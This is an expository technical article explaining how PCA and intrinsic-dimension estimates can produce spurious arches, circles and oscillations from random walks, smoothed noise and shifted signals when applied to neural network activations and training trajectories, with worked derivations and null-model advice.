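# Spurious structure from PCA and intrinsic-dimension estimators in neural network activations and training

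## What PCA and dimension estimates measure, and what makes a result spurious

Principal component analysis (PCA) and intrinsic-dimension estimation are statistical methods for describing the shape of data with too many coordinates to plot. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most. An intrinsic-dimension estimator estimates how many coordinates are needed to locate a point within the data. Researchers apply both methods to neural networks, particularly large language models, to study the numbers a network computes between input and output and how the network changes during training. They have reported circles, curves, turning points and surprisingly small dimensions. The same methods can produce the same shapes from random walks, smooth noise or samples of certain sizes, so a reported circle may or may not be good evidence of how a network works.

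### Clouds and paths of points

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes for one input at one layer and position. In a language model, the position is the place of a token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and most of the activations that people study in them come from the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding, which is the vector that represents the token at the input, and the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers use these terms loosely, and *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) treats "activations", "representations" and "hidden states" as three names for the residual stream.

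These vectors range from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 4,096 numbers, so it is one point in a space with 4,096 axes. One activation from each of a thousand prompts gives a cloud of a thousand points, and one token's activations at successive layers form a path.

Training also produces a path, called a training trajectory, which is the sequence of a network's parameters or outputs recorded at successive training steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, use parameters. Their larger example is the image classifier ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, so each saved checkpoint is a point with about 25 million coordinates. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*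 (2025) instead runs each checkpoint on a sample of inputs and treats the list of outputs as the point.

Researchers summarise activations by shape partly because the individual coordinates are hard to read. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour. The rotation would change what each coordinate means but preserve distances and angles, so a ring of points would remain a ring. Researchers also hope that the shape reflects the computation, so that a ring of points for the twelve months, for example, would show that the model handles the calendar as a cycle.

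### Principal component analysis

PCA starts with a matrix that has n rows, one for each data point, and d columns. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) uses residual-stream vectors as the rows. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries gives the centred matrix X, which places the mean of the points at the origin.

The first principal component is the unit-length direction along which the points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the d-by-d covariance matrix XᵀX (omitting the usual division by n, which rescales all the eigenvalues equally). An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the stretch factor, or eigenvalue λ, measures how much the data vary in that direction. A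 component's explained variance is its share of the total variance, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

For 25 million parameters the covariance matrix would have 625 trillion entries. Fortunately there is a way round. The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, is the table of inner products between all pairs of centred points, and it is only n by n. Suppose u is one of its unit-length eigenvectors, so that XXᵀu = λu. Multiply both sides by Xᵀ and regroup:

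XᵀX(Xᵀu) = λ(Xᵀu).

So Xᵀu is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √λ, so dividing it by √λ gives a unit vector. Projecting the data onto that unit vector gives XXᵀu/√λ = √λ·u. The eigenvectors of the small matrix, each multiplied by its √λ, are therefore the coordinates that a PCA plot displays.

A toy case makes this concrete. Take a network with four parameters and save it three times during training.

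| Checkpoint | Parameters | After centring | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 2, 0) | (−1, −3, −1, −3) | −4 | 2 |
| B | (1, 5, 1, 5) | (−2, 2, −2, 2) | 0 | −4 |
| C | (6, 4, 6, 4) | (3, 1, 3, 1) | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns come from the four-by-four covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 32, and (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 24. Halving each eigenvector gives it length one, and projecting the centred points onto these unit vectors gives the coordinates.

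Now the other route. The inner products between the centred checkpoints are these:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −8 | −12 |
| B | −8 | 16 | −8 |
| C | −12 | −8 | 20 |

This table has eigenvectors (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1), again with eigenvalues 32 and 24. Scaling the eigenvectors to length one and multiplying them by √32 and √24 respectively gives (−4, 0, 4) and (2, −4, 2), the same coordinates as before. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a plot may appear mirrored. The first component explains 32/56 of the variance, or 57%, and the second the other 43%.

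Any three points lie in a plane, so the two components would explain all the variance in this plot whatever the run had done. Three points that are not on one line must also form a bend, so the path's fall from A to B and rise to C isn't evidence that the run changed course at B.

The Gram matrix contains only the similarities between points, so two data sets with the same Gram matrix have the same PCA plot, whatever produced them. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that the eigenvectors of this matrix are cosine waves for a long random walk in many dimensions, where each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. Any other data set with a similar Gram matrix will have much the same PCA plot.

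Explained variance measures how much of the spread in the data lies along a direction, not what that direction represents. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) contains an example from activations for puzzles that include paradoxes and contradictions. At one layer, a single component explained 92.2% of the variance, but it tracked the length of the activation vectors almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99995). When the vectors were rescaled to length one, the share fell to 26.1%. The 92.2% mostly reflected differences in vector length, so it was not evidence of a strong code for paradox.

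### Intrinsic dimension

Points scattered over a sheet of paper rolled loosely like a Swiss roll vary in three directions, and PCA will find all three. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe data locally, regardless of how many coordinates were recorded. The sheet's intrinsic dimension is two, because any point on it can be located by how far along the sheet it is and how far up.

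Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, distinguish intrinsic dimension from embedding dimension, the number of linear dimensions needed to capture a chosen share of the variance, commonly 80%. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one because an angle is enough to locate any point on it, but a flat ring occupies two linear dimensions and a warped ring can occupy any number. The participation ratio also measures linear dimension, but without a variance cutoff. It is the square of the sum of the PCA eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For the three checkpoints it is 56²/(32² + 24²) = 1.96, which is close to two because the two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

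The linear count is an upper limit on the intrinsic dimension if it includes every direction with any variance. With a variance threshold, it can fall below the intrinsic dimension. A flat strip of paper 100 centimetres long and one centimetre wide has 99.99% of its variance along its length, so any ordinary threshold counts one direction, even though the strip is two-dimensional. The two numbers measure different things, but *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) uses the estimated intrinsic dimension of residual-stream paths to decide how many principal components to keep. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, so that rule would keep one component and flatten the ring into a line segment.

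The measured dimension also depends on the distance scale. From far away, a rolled sheet of paper looks like a point. From closer, it looks like a solid tube, because points on neighbouring turns are close together in space though far apart along the paper. It looks like a two-dimensional sheet only at distances smaller than the gap between turns, and at the scale of the paper's thickness it is a solid again. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Collider Events and Model-Independent Searches in 100 Dimensions* (2025), a particle-physics paper, tests its estimator on a simulated Swiss roll, where the estimate settles at two for a clean roll and at three once noise thickens the sheet. A finite sample also limits how small the scale can be, because below the typical spacing between points there are no neighbours to measure. Most estimators in current use rely on the distances between a point and its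 nearest neighbours, so their results depend on scale, noise and the spacing of the points.

Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, argue that a data set has no intrinsic dimension. A single curve can always be drawn through all the points, so any data set could be called one-dimensional. Only the distribution behind the points has a dimension, and estimating it requires assumptions, most importantly that the points are independent draws. Successive checkpoints of a training run are not independent.

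### A warning from neuroscience

Much of this toolkit came to language models from neuroscience, where researchers record many neurons at once and analyse the same kind of table, with neurons as columns, and where they had already warned about its pitfalls. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, separated a weak principle, that reducing dimensions is a convenient way to look at data, from a strong one, that the brain really computes with those few dimensions. He showed that innocent analysis choices can easily favour either principle, since shorter time-steps raise the measured dimension and smoothing the recordings tends to lower it. Researchers can also agree on the number of dimensions but disagree about whether it is high. One team found that 128 components captured about 86% of the variance of some 10,000 mouse neurons and called the activity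 high-dimensional, while Humphries remarked that 128 is roughly 1% of the possible number. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discussed Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that PCA produces oscillations from signals that are merely smooth, and warned that plots of one strong component against another "will often have apparently interpretable shapes". *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* cites Shinn when cautioning readers about turning points in training plots.

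### Where a pattern can come from

Some patterns come from the method and need not exist in the data. The standard example is pure noise with equal variance in every direction. In any finite sample, a few directions vary slightly more by chance. PCA sorts components by variance, so the explained variance slopes downward as if some directions mattered more. Small samples also distort dimension estimates. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximation of this effect for evenly scaled data. Under that approximation, a representation with a true participation ratio of 100 has a measured ratio of about 50 with 100 inputs and a very large number of neurons, and about 33 with 100 inputs and 100 neurons.

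Other patterns are generic. They are in the data and would reappear in a fresh sample, but they would also appear in any other data that change smoothly in time, space or order. Examples include the oscillations that Shinn described and the wave-like components that PCA extracts from photographs of ordinary scenes. Generic patterns are especially misleading because the usual checks for chance, such as collecting more data or doing a second run, only make them look more convincing.

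Researchers hope to find a pattern specific to what the network computes. Jazayeri and Ostojic describe a convincing example from the brain, in recordings of mouse neurons that track which way the head points. The population's activity lies on a ring, position on the ring matches the animal's heading, and the ring persists during REM sleep. Humphries adds that in fruit flies there is direct evidence, which does not rely on PCA, of neurons arranged in a ring that sustain a moving bump of activity for the current heading.

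An artifact is a pattern that the method would also return if the claimed structure were absent. Whether a pattern is an artifact therefore depends on the claim. For example, an arch in a PCA plot of training is good evidence that checkpoints close in time resemble one another, but poor evidence that the network switched strategies halfway through.

### Null models

A null model is a set of artificial data that keeps generic properties of the real data, such as smoothness, but lacks the claimed structure. Running the same analysis on both datasets shows whether the method gives similar results without that structure.

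The usefulness of a null model depends on which properties of the data it preserves. Binnie and colleagues describe a common recipe that shuffles each column of the data matrix independently. This keeps each feature's variance but removes the relations between features, so repeated shuffles show what eigenvalues chance alone would give. The recipe is a fair test of whether a declining eigenvalue spectrum is just sorted noise. It is much too easy for a training trajectory to pass, because shuffling also destroys the order of the checkpoints. Even a plain random walk, which contains only accumulated noise, would pass comfortably. A claim about a turning point needs a null model that is itself a smooth path, with the same number of steps and dimensions as the real trajectory.

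Some researchers compare their results with a description of a known artifact instead of with simulated data. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which examines networks trained on arithmetic and nuclear physics, notes that in Shinn's phantom oscillations each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies explain more variance. It argues that its own components look different, for instance because they show an even-odd split among proton numbers. This is a reasonable argument against that particular artifact, but unlike a simulated null model, it doesn't measure how often other smooth or random data would produce equally striking patterns.

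## Why the principal components of a random walk are cosine waves

The simplest null model for a path is a random walk, which has no cycle or built-in turning point. Yet when the walk has many dimensions, its principal components are cosine waves. The first carries about 61% of the variance, and plotting the second against the first gives an arch. Moore and Ahmed (2017) calculated the variances in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional* while studying the evolution of influenza. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then derived the curves and extended the result to walks that look more like neural network training.

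### From random steps to a fixed Gram matrix

If the steps are ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ, the position after t steps is their running total:

xₜ = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₜ.

Suppose the steps average zero and are scaled so that their mean squared length is one. In a space with many dimensions, two independent steps are almost always close to perpendicular. If the noise is equally strong in all d directions, the inner product of two steps is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Each step's inner product with itself is close to one.

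The inner product of two positions is therefore about the number of steps they share. Positions x₃ and x₇ share the first three steps, so their inner product is about 3. In general, the inner product of xₛ and xₜ is about min(s, t), the smaller of the two step numbers. This value depends only on s and t, so all high-dimensional walks of the same length have almost the same Gram matrix and almost the same PCA plot.

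PCA uses centred positions. To centre the Gram matrix, subtract from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the mean of the whole table. For a walk of four steps, the table before centring is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₃ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| x₄ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

After centring, with every entry multiplied by 8 to clear the fractions, it is:

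| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7 | 1 | −3 | −5 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| x₃ | −3 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| x₄ | −5 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

The diagonal adds up to 20, so the total variance is 20/8 = 2.5.

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

Call the centred Gram matrix A. The easiest way to its eigenvectors is through a simpler matrix. Let D be the matrix that turns a list of n numbers into the n − 1 differences between neighbours. Applied to the positions, D recovers the steps ξ₂ to ξₙ. These are perpendicular and have length one, so DADᵀ is the identity matrix. Now define L = DᵀD. Then

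LAL = Dᵀ(DADᵀ)D = DᵀD = L.

Both A and L turn a constant list into zeros. On lists whose entries sum to zero, L has an inverse, and the equation shows that this inverse is A. So A and L have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvector with nonzero eigenvalue μ for L has eigenvalue 1/μ for A.

L has −1s on either side of its diagonal, and 2s along the diagonal except for a 1 at each end. Away from the ends, a list u is an eigenvector of L if

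2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁ = μuₜ.

A cosine wave satisfies this equation. By the identity cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the two neighbours of any point on a wave of frequency ω add up to 2 cos ω times the point itself, so μ = 2 − 2 cos ω. The ends determine which frequencies can occur. The first and last entries have only one neighbour each, and the equation holds there only if the wave is level at both ends, as though u₀ = u₁ and uₙ₊₁ = uₙ. Waves that are level at both ends contain a whole number of half-cycles:

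uₜ = cos(πk(t − ½)/n), for k = 1, 2, …, n − 1.

The variance along component k is therefore

λₖ = 1/(2 − 2 cos(πk/n)).

Slow waves have the largest variances because μ measures how much a wave changes from one step to the next, and a slow wave barely changes.

For the four-step walk, the formula gives eigenvalues of 1.71, 0.50 and 0.29. They add up to 2.5, as they should, and the shares are 68%, 20% and 12%. Component 2 is easy to check by hand, since multiplying the table of eighths by (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (4, −4, −4, 4), and 4/8 is 0.50. The PCA plot has these coordinates:

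| Position | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| x₂ | 0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| x₃ | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| x₄ | −0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |

Economists encountered the same problem in data such as prices and output, which also wander. In *Spurious Factor Analysis*, Onatski and Wang (2021) showed that PCA of many unrelated wandering series appears to reveal a few common causes. Their *Supplement to “Spurious Factor Analysis”* (2021) contains an exact proof of the cosine formulas for any number of steps.

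Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein gave a less rigorous derivation. They replaced the walk's difference matrix with a circulant one, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. A reviewer of their paper complained of an "extremely precarious level of rigor". Rigor matters at this step because the circulant matrix describes a walk that ends where it began. The principal components of such a walk are complete cycles, which come in sine and cosine pairs with equal variance, so a plot of the top two would be a circle instead of the arch produced by an ordinary walk's half-cycles. The paper's final formula for the ordinary walk still has the correct half-cycles.

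### How the variance divides

The diagonal of A adds up to (n² − 1)/6, the total that Moore and Ahmed give. In a long walk, 2 − 2 cos(πk/n) is close to (πk/n)² for the leading components, so λₖ is close to n²/(π²k²). Dividing by the total gives the share of component k:

6/(π²k²).

The first principal component of the random walk explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. The first twelve together explain 95%. The participation ratio tends to exactly 2.5, even though every step goes in a new direction and the walk's n positions span n − 1 dimensions. A participation ratio of two or three is therefore weak evidence that something confines a path to a few dimensions.

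Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reach the same shares less directly. They first divide by n(n + 1)/2, the total variance before centring, which is about three times too large. This would give component 1 only 20% of the variance and all the components together a third. They then rescale the shares to add up to one, which cancels the discrepancy.

A study of influenza shows how such a result can mislead. Researchers had mapped strains of the H3N2 virus by how differently antibodies react to them, and found that adding dimensions beyond five didn't improve the fit. Moore and Ahmed generated artificial measurements from a random walk in 100 dimensions and analysed them the same way, with multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that places points to reproduce given distances. A two-dimensional map predicted held-out distances as well as maps with more dimensions. Based on how distances between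 real strains grew over the years, Moore and Ahmed concluded that a random walk in fewer than ten dimensions was unlikely to have produced the influenza data.

### Arches and loops

At step t, the coordinate on component k is √(2λₖ/n) · cos(πk(t − ½)/n). Let θ stand for the angle π(t − ½)/n, which runs from roughly 0 to π over the walk, and let a be the height of the first wave. Since λ₂ is about a quarter of λ₁, the second wave is half as high:

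p₁ = a cos θ and p₂ = (a/2) cos 2θ.

The identity cos 2θ = 2 cos² θ − 1 turns these into

p₂ = p₁²/a − a/2,

which is a parabola. It is half as tall as it is wide, and since the sign of a component is arbitrary, it may open upwards or downwards. Hess (2004), in *ED analysis*, gave the same two waves in a mailing-list reply about molecular simulations, to explain the "pretty semi-circumference shape" in a plot.

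Plotting one sinusoid against another gives a Lissajous curve, and the other pairs of components give more complicated ones. Component 3 against component 1 is an S-shaped cubic. Component 3 against component 2 crosses itself once and encloses a loop, although the walk almost certainly never returned to an earlier position.

The arch turns at the midpoint of the recording. If we extend the walk to twice its original length and rerun PCA on the whole path, the turn moves to the original endpoint. The turn's location therefore depends on when the recording started and stopped, and the walk's behavior need not have changed there.

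Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the simulated and predicted waves generally differed by less than the thickness of the plotted lines. The variance shares also agreed closely, with a slight excess in the largest components. The effect is familiar in molecular simulation. The *Covariance analysis* page in the manual for GROMACS, a simulation package, warns that if component 1 resembles a half cosine and component 2 a full cosine, the user may be looking at noise.

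A popular explanation of these waves is that the Gram matrix is roughly Toeplitz, meaning that the similarity of two positions depends only on how many steps separate them. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (hardmath123, 2020) gives this explanation, with code for a walk of 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions. The approximation is crude for a random walk, because a Toeplitz matrix has a constant diagonal, while in a long walk the diagonal entries of A are four times as large at the ends as in the middle. The derivation through L doesn't assume that the matrix is Toeplitz.

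### Uneven noise, drift and momentum

Real training noise is stronger in some directions than in others. To test whether the result holds for uneven noise, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein gave the steps a randomly chosen covariance matrix and ran 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions. The curves were noisier but still recognisable, and the shares of variance still followed the 1/k² law except in the largest components. The test was fairly mild, because noise generated this way has a participation ratio of about 500 out of a possible 1,000.

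Training also has a direction, since its steps are meant to reduce the loss. The simplest way to model this is to add a drift, a constant vector of length m, to every step. After n steps, the drift contributes m²n/(m²n + 2) of the total variance, so its share approaches 100% as the walk grows longer. If the drift is a tenth as long as the random part of a step, its share is 83% after 1,000 steps. Component 1 captures some of the random motion as well as the drift, so it explains about 93% of the variance.

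The other components then don't behave quite like those of a walk without drift, although Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein remark that they do. The leading wave of a driftless walk is a half cosine, which has a correlation of 0.99 with a straight line, so component 1 has already accounted for nearly all of it. Component 2 is a full cosine, as it is without drift, because a full cosine is symmetric about the midpoint and so has no correlation with a straight line. The arch therefore remains, but it is much shallower relative to its width, and its ends turn slightly outwards, as they do in Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's plots of ResNet-50.

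With momentum, a common feature of training algorithms, each step includes a fraction γ of the previous one. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula for the variances amounts to multiplying λₖ by

1/(1 + γ² − 2γ cos(πk/n)).

For slow waves, this factor is close to 1/(1 − γ)² regardless of k, so in a very long walk the components' shares of the variance stay the same. Faster waves gain less, which shifts variance towards the leading components when the walk is short. Simulations with 1,000 steps matched the formula closely, except in the leading components at γ = 0.999, where momentum lasts about 1,000 steps and the walk ended before it reached a steady state.

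### A pull towards a centre

Near a minimum of the loss, the gradient pulls the parameters back as noise pushes them away. The standard model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, known in its discrete form as AR(1):

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + ξₜ.

When α = 0 the process is the free walk, and when α = 1 each position is an independent sample. For values in between, the influence of earlier positions decays over about 1/α steps.

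Such a process keeps crossing the centre in one dimension, but in many dimensions it almost never comes near it. It moves like a free walk at first, until it reaches a distance of 1/√(α(2 − α)), where the pull towards the centre balances the outward push of the random steps. It then moves over a sphere of that radius. For α = 0.01 the radius is about 7, and the process reaches it in roughly 50 steps.

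The components are still approximately waves. Replacing the free walk's difference xₜ − xₜ₋₁ with xₜ − (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ in the derivation changes the variances to approximately

λₖ = 1/(α² + (1 − α)π²k²/n²).

The α² in the denominator is the same for every component. When α is small, it outweighs the other term until k reaches about αn/π, so roughly the first αn/π components have similar variances. PCA can't tell apart waves that have equal variance, because any mixture of them has the same variance too. Chance then decides which mixtures it returns, and the clean curves disappear. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's plots of 1,000-step processes follow this pattern:

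| α | Memory, 1/α (steps) | αn/π | Curves in the PCA plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.03 | Almost identical to a free walk |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.3 | Visible deviations begin |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3 | Larger deviations |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | Unrecognisable |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give the frequency in this formula as 2πk/n, although they use πk/n for the free walk. The two frequencies can't both be right, because setting α to zero should give the free walk. A numerical check also supports πk/n. It uses α = 0.01 and n = 1,000 and assumes the process has already settled onto its sphere. The first row below comes from solving numerically for the waves in the limit of many small steps.

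| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical solution | 19% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| Formula with πk/n | 20% | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| Formula with 2πk/n | 36% | 19% | 11% | 7% |

*Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) provides an independent check for a weaker pull, with αn = 1. Its first three frequencies, in radians over the whole recording, are 3.68, 6.39 and 9.53, which are close to π, 2π and 3π rather than 2π, 4π and 6π. The extra factor of two probably comes from the circulant approximation, in which each frequency 2πk/n belongs to a pair of components. When the components are sorted by variance and numbered individually, their average spacing is π/n again.

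Even πk/n is only approximate here. SAS's *An explicit formula for eigenvalues of an AR(1) correlation matrix* (2025) gives formulas for the version without centring, but they require solving for the frequencies numerically. Statisticians also call the resulting arch a horseshoe. De Leeuw's *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* analyses how it arises when similarity falls by a constant factor with each step of separation, as it does in a stationary Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

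In a real network the pull would be strong in some directions and weak in others. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein argue that the weakly pulled directions come to dominate, because the walk can keep wandering for long only in those directions, and that the plot then resembles that of a free walk. Onatski and Wang's calculations support this. When they spread αn evenly between 0 and 10 across dimensions, component 1 explained 38% of the variance, twice the 19% in the table above, where αn is 10 in every dimension.

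In an early case from economics, Harald Uhlig was examining a study that had extracted common factors from 245 quarterly economic series. He generated artificial series that were just as persistent but independent of one another, and PCA explained about as much of their variance as it had in the real data. The match was so close that he at first suspected a bug in his code.

### Where the cosines disappear

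The derivation assumed far more dimensions than steps, which is stricter than necessary. Onatski and Wang's theorems instead require the random steps to spread over many effective dimensions, which they show in the supplement amounts to a large participation ratio for the noise. The number of steps can then exceed the number of dimensions. In simulations with 1,000 steps and a mixture of weak pulls, they measured the overlap between each component and its predicted wave, where 1 is a perfect match. In 100 dimensions, the overlap was typically 0.96 for component 1 and 0.88 for component 3. In 20 dimensions, it was typically 0.78 and 0.53.

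The variance shares are more robust than the curves. Moore and Ahmed found that component 1 of a free walk explains about 61% of the variance on average even in ten dimensions, though the figure varies more between walks. If a single direction carries most of the noise, component 1 follows the jagged path along that direction. It explains even more of the variance, but its shape is different for every walk.

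Including coordinates that don't wander does little to prevent spurious components. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) reports them in simulations of 100 unrelated variables, only some of which wandered. The wandering variables dominate the PCA because their variance grows with the length of the recording.

Measurement noise blurs the waves, starting with the faster ones, but some can still be detected even when the walk's steps are much smaller than the noise. Onatski and Wang's supplement has formulas for a long free walk under independent noise. If the walk has 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and the noise in each coordinate is 200 times as large as a typical step, component 1 should still have an overlap of 0.84 with the half cosine and component 2 an overlap of 0.54 with the full cosine, while the third wave should be lost.

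The waves vanish when the points are independent samples, because PCA then has only chance differences to sort. Activations from a thousand unrelated prompts, one per prompt, are closer to independent samples than to a walk, so the random-walk result can't explain a curve in them. The differences between successive points of a free walk are also independent samples, because they are the walk's steps. Onatski and Wang therefore advise researchers always to repeat the analysis on the differences between successive points.

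## How smooth or shifted signals produce oscillations that are not in the data

PCA returns wave-shaped components from random walks, and also from almost any data in which the similarity of two points depends only on how far apart they are in time, space or order. In *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), Maxwell Shinn named the effect and traced it to two common properties of data, smoothness and shifts. In shifted data, copies of a pattern occur at slightly different times or places.

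### Smooth noise on a ring

The simplest case is a ring of twelve evenly spaced points, each assigned thousands of independent random numbers as coordinates. Smoothing replaces each point's value in every coordinate with the average of that value and its two neighbours' values. Adjacent points then share two of the three numbers behind each average, points two steps apart share one, and more distant points share none. If each point's inner product with itself is scaled to 1, its inner products with points one, two and three steps away are about 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

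Let cⱼ be the similarity of points j steps apart. Multiplying the Gram matrix by the wave uᵢ = cos(ωi) adds up the wave's values around the ring, weighted by their similarity to point i. The points j steps away on either side have the same weight. By the cosine identity from the random-walk derivation, their values add up to 2 cos(ωj) cos(ωi). The whole sum is therefore cos(ωi) times

λ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos ω + 2c₂ cos 2ω + …

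This number is the same for every point, so the wave is an eigenvector. The argument works for any similarities that depend only on separation, as long as the wave fits a whole number of cycles round the ring. The similarities determine how much variance each wave has, but not its shape.

For the twelve smoothed points, the variances are:

| Cycles round the ring | Variance of each component | Components | Combined share |
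|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2 | 55% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 2 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The top two components are a sine and a cosine with equal variance, so the PCA plot is a circle with the twelve points in order. The circle correctly shows that each point resembles its neighbours and that the last point resembles the first. It is not evidence of an oscillation, because the data are only smoothed noise. Without the smoothing, the twelve points would be independent samples and the circle would disappear. The rings of months that researchers have found in language models are likewise not evidence of an oscillation by themselves.

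If the points lie on a line, the Gram matrix still has constant diagonals, but its rows no longer wrap around. *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (Novembre and Stephens, 2008) notes that the eigenvectors of such a matrix approach sinusoids as the matrix grows. The waves now come in half-cycles and the plot is an arch, as for the random walk. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) finds the same correspondence in physics, where the components of a system that looks the same from every site of a lattice correspond to Fourier modes, which are sine or cosine waves of a single frequency.

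Image compression depends on this regularity. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so the principal components of photographs are close to a standard set of two-dimensional cosine waves. Novembre and Stephens explain that JPEG can use this set for every picture instead of storing new components each time. We therefore learn almost nothing about any particular photograph from its components.

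### One signal with different delays

Shifts can produce extra components even when every recorded signal has the same simple shape. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016) explain this in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* with a bell-shaped signal and a Taylor expansion, which approximates a shifted curve using the original curve's derivatives.

Suppose that every neuron in a recording fires in the same burst, f(t) = exp(−t²/2w²), with a width w of 100 milliseconds, but some neurons fire early and others late. The activity of a neuron with delay τ is

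f(t − τ) ≈ f(t) − τf′(t) + ½τ²f″(t).

For example, 100 milliseconds after its peak, an undelayed burst has fallen to 0.607 of its maximum. For a neuron delayed by 20 milliseconds, the first-derivative term adds 0.121, giving 0.728 at the same moment, compared with the exact value of 0.726.

Each neuron's activity is therefore approximately a mixture of three fixed curves. The burst f is a single hump, f′ has a peak followed by a trough, and f″ has a trough between two peaks. PCA returns similar curves, adjusted to be at right angles to one another. The first never crosses zero, the second crosses it once, and the third crosses it twice, much like a series of waves, although no neuron's activity has more than one hump.

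If the delays follow a bell curve with standard deviation s and the recording is much longer than the burst, the variances can be calculated exactly. Each component has q times the variance of the one before, where

q = s²/(w² + s² + w√(w² + 2s²)).

For a burst with w = 100 milliseconds, this gives:

| Spread of delays, s | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 98% | 2% | less than 0.1% |
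| 50 ms | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 100 ms | 73% | 20% | 5% |
| 200 ms | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

Plotting component 2 against component 1 gives a closed loop, because component 1 rises and falls once while component 2 is positive during the rise and negative during the fall, or the reverse. The loop looks like a rotation, and neuroscientists have disputed whether some reported rotations in the motor cortex have a similar origin.

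Kobak and colleagues found a possible case in their analysis of animals making decisions. Some of the decision-related components resembled derivatives of the first one, so they could reflect a single decision signal that reaches different neurons at slightly different times, rather than several distinct signals.

The order of processing can also matter. *How does neural activity encode spontaneous motor behavior in zebrafish larvae?* (2020) compares two versions of PCA, one of which averages the recordings first. When the recordings were averaged first, components 3 and 4 looked like sinusoids over a three-second window. According to the paper, averaging had turned a small offset between two hidden signals into an oscillation, and the study used the other version.

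When the shifts can be as long as the recording, the components become full sine and cosine waves. Konstantin (2012) showed this in a blog post by making 1,000 copies of a jagged signal, shifting each by a random amount and wrapping the end round to the beginning. The signal had 50 random levels, each lasting five time points. PCA returned sines and cosines at the frequencies that were strongest in the original signal, so the leading wave need not be the slowest. The random shifts made the similarity between two time points depend only on their separation, so the argument for the ring applied even though the signal wasn't smooth.

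### Why the waves pass ordinary checks

Shinn showed that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. Cross-validation tests whether components found in one part of the data also explain variance in another part. PCA produces nearly the same waves from two samples of the same smooth process, so the components pass the test.

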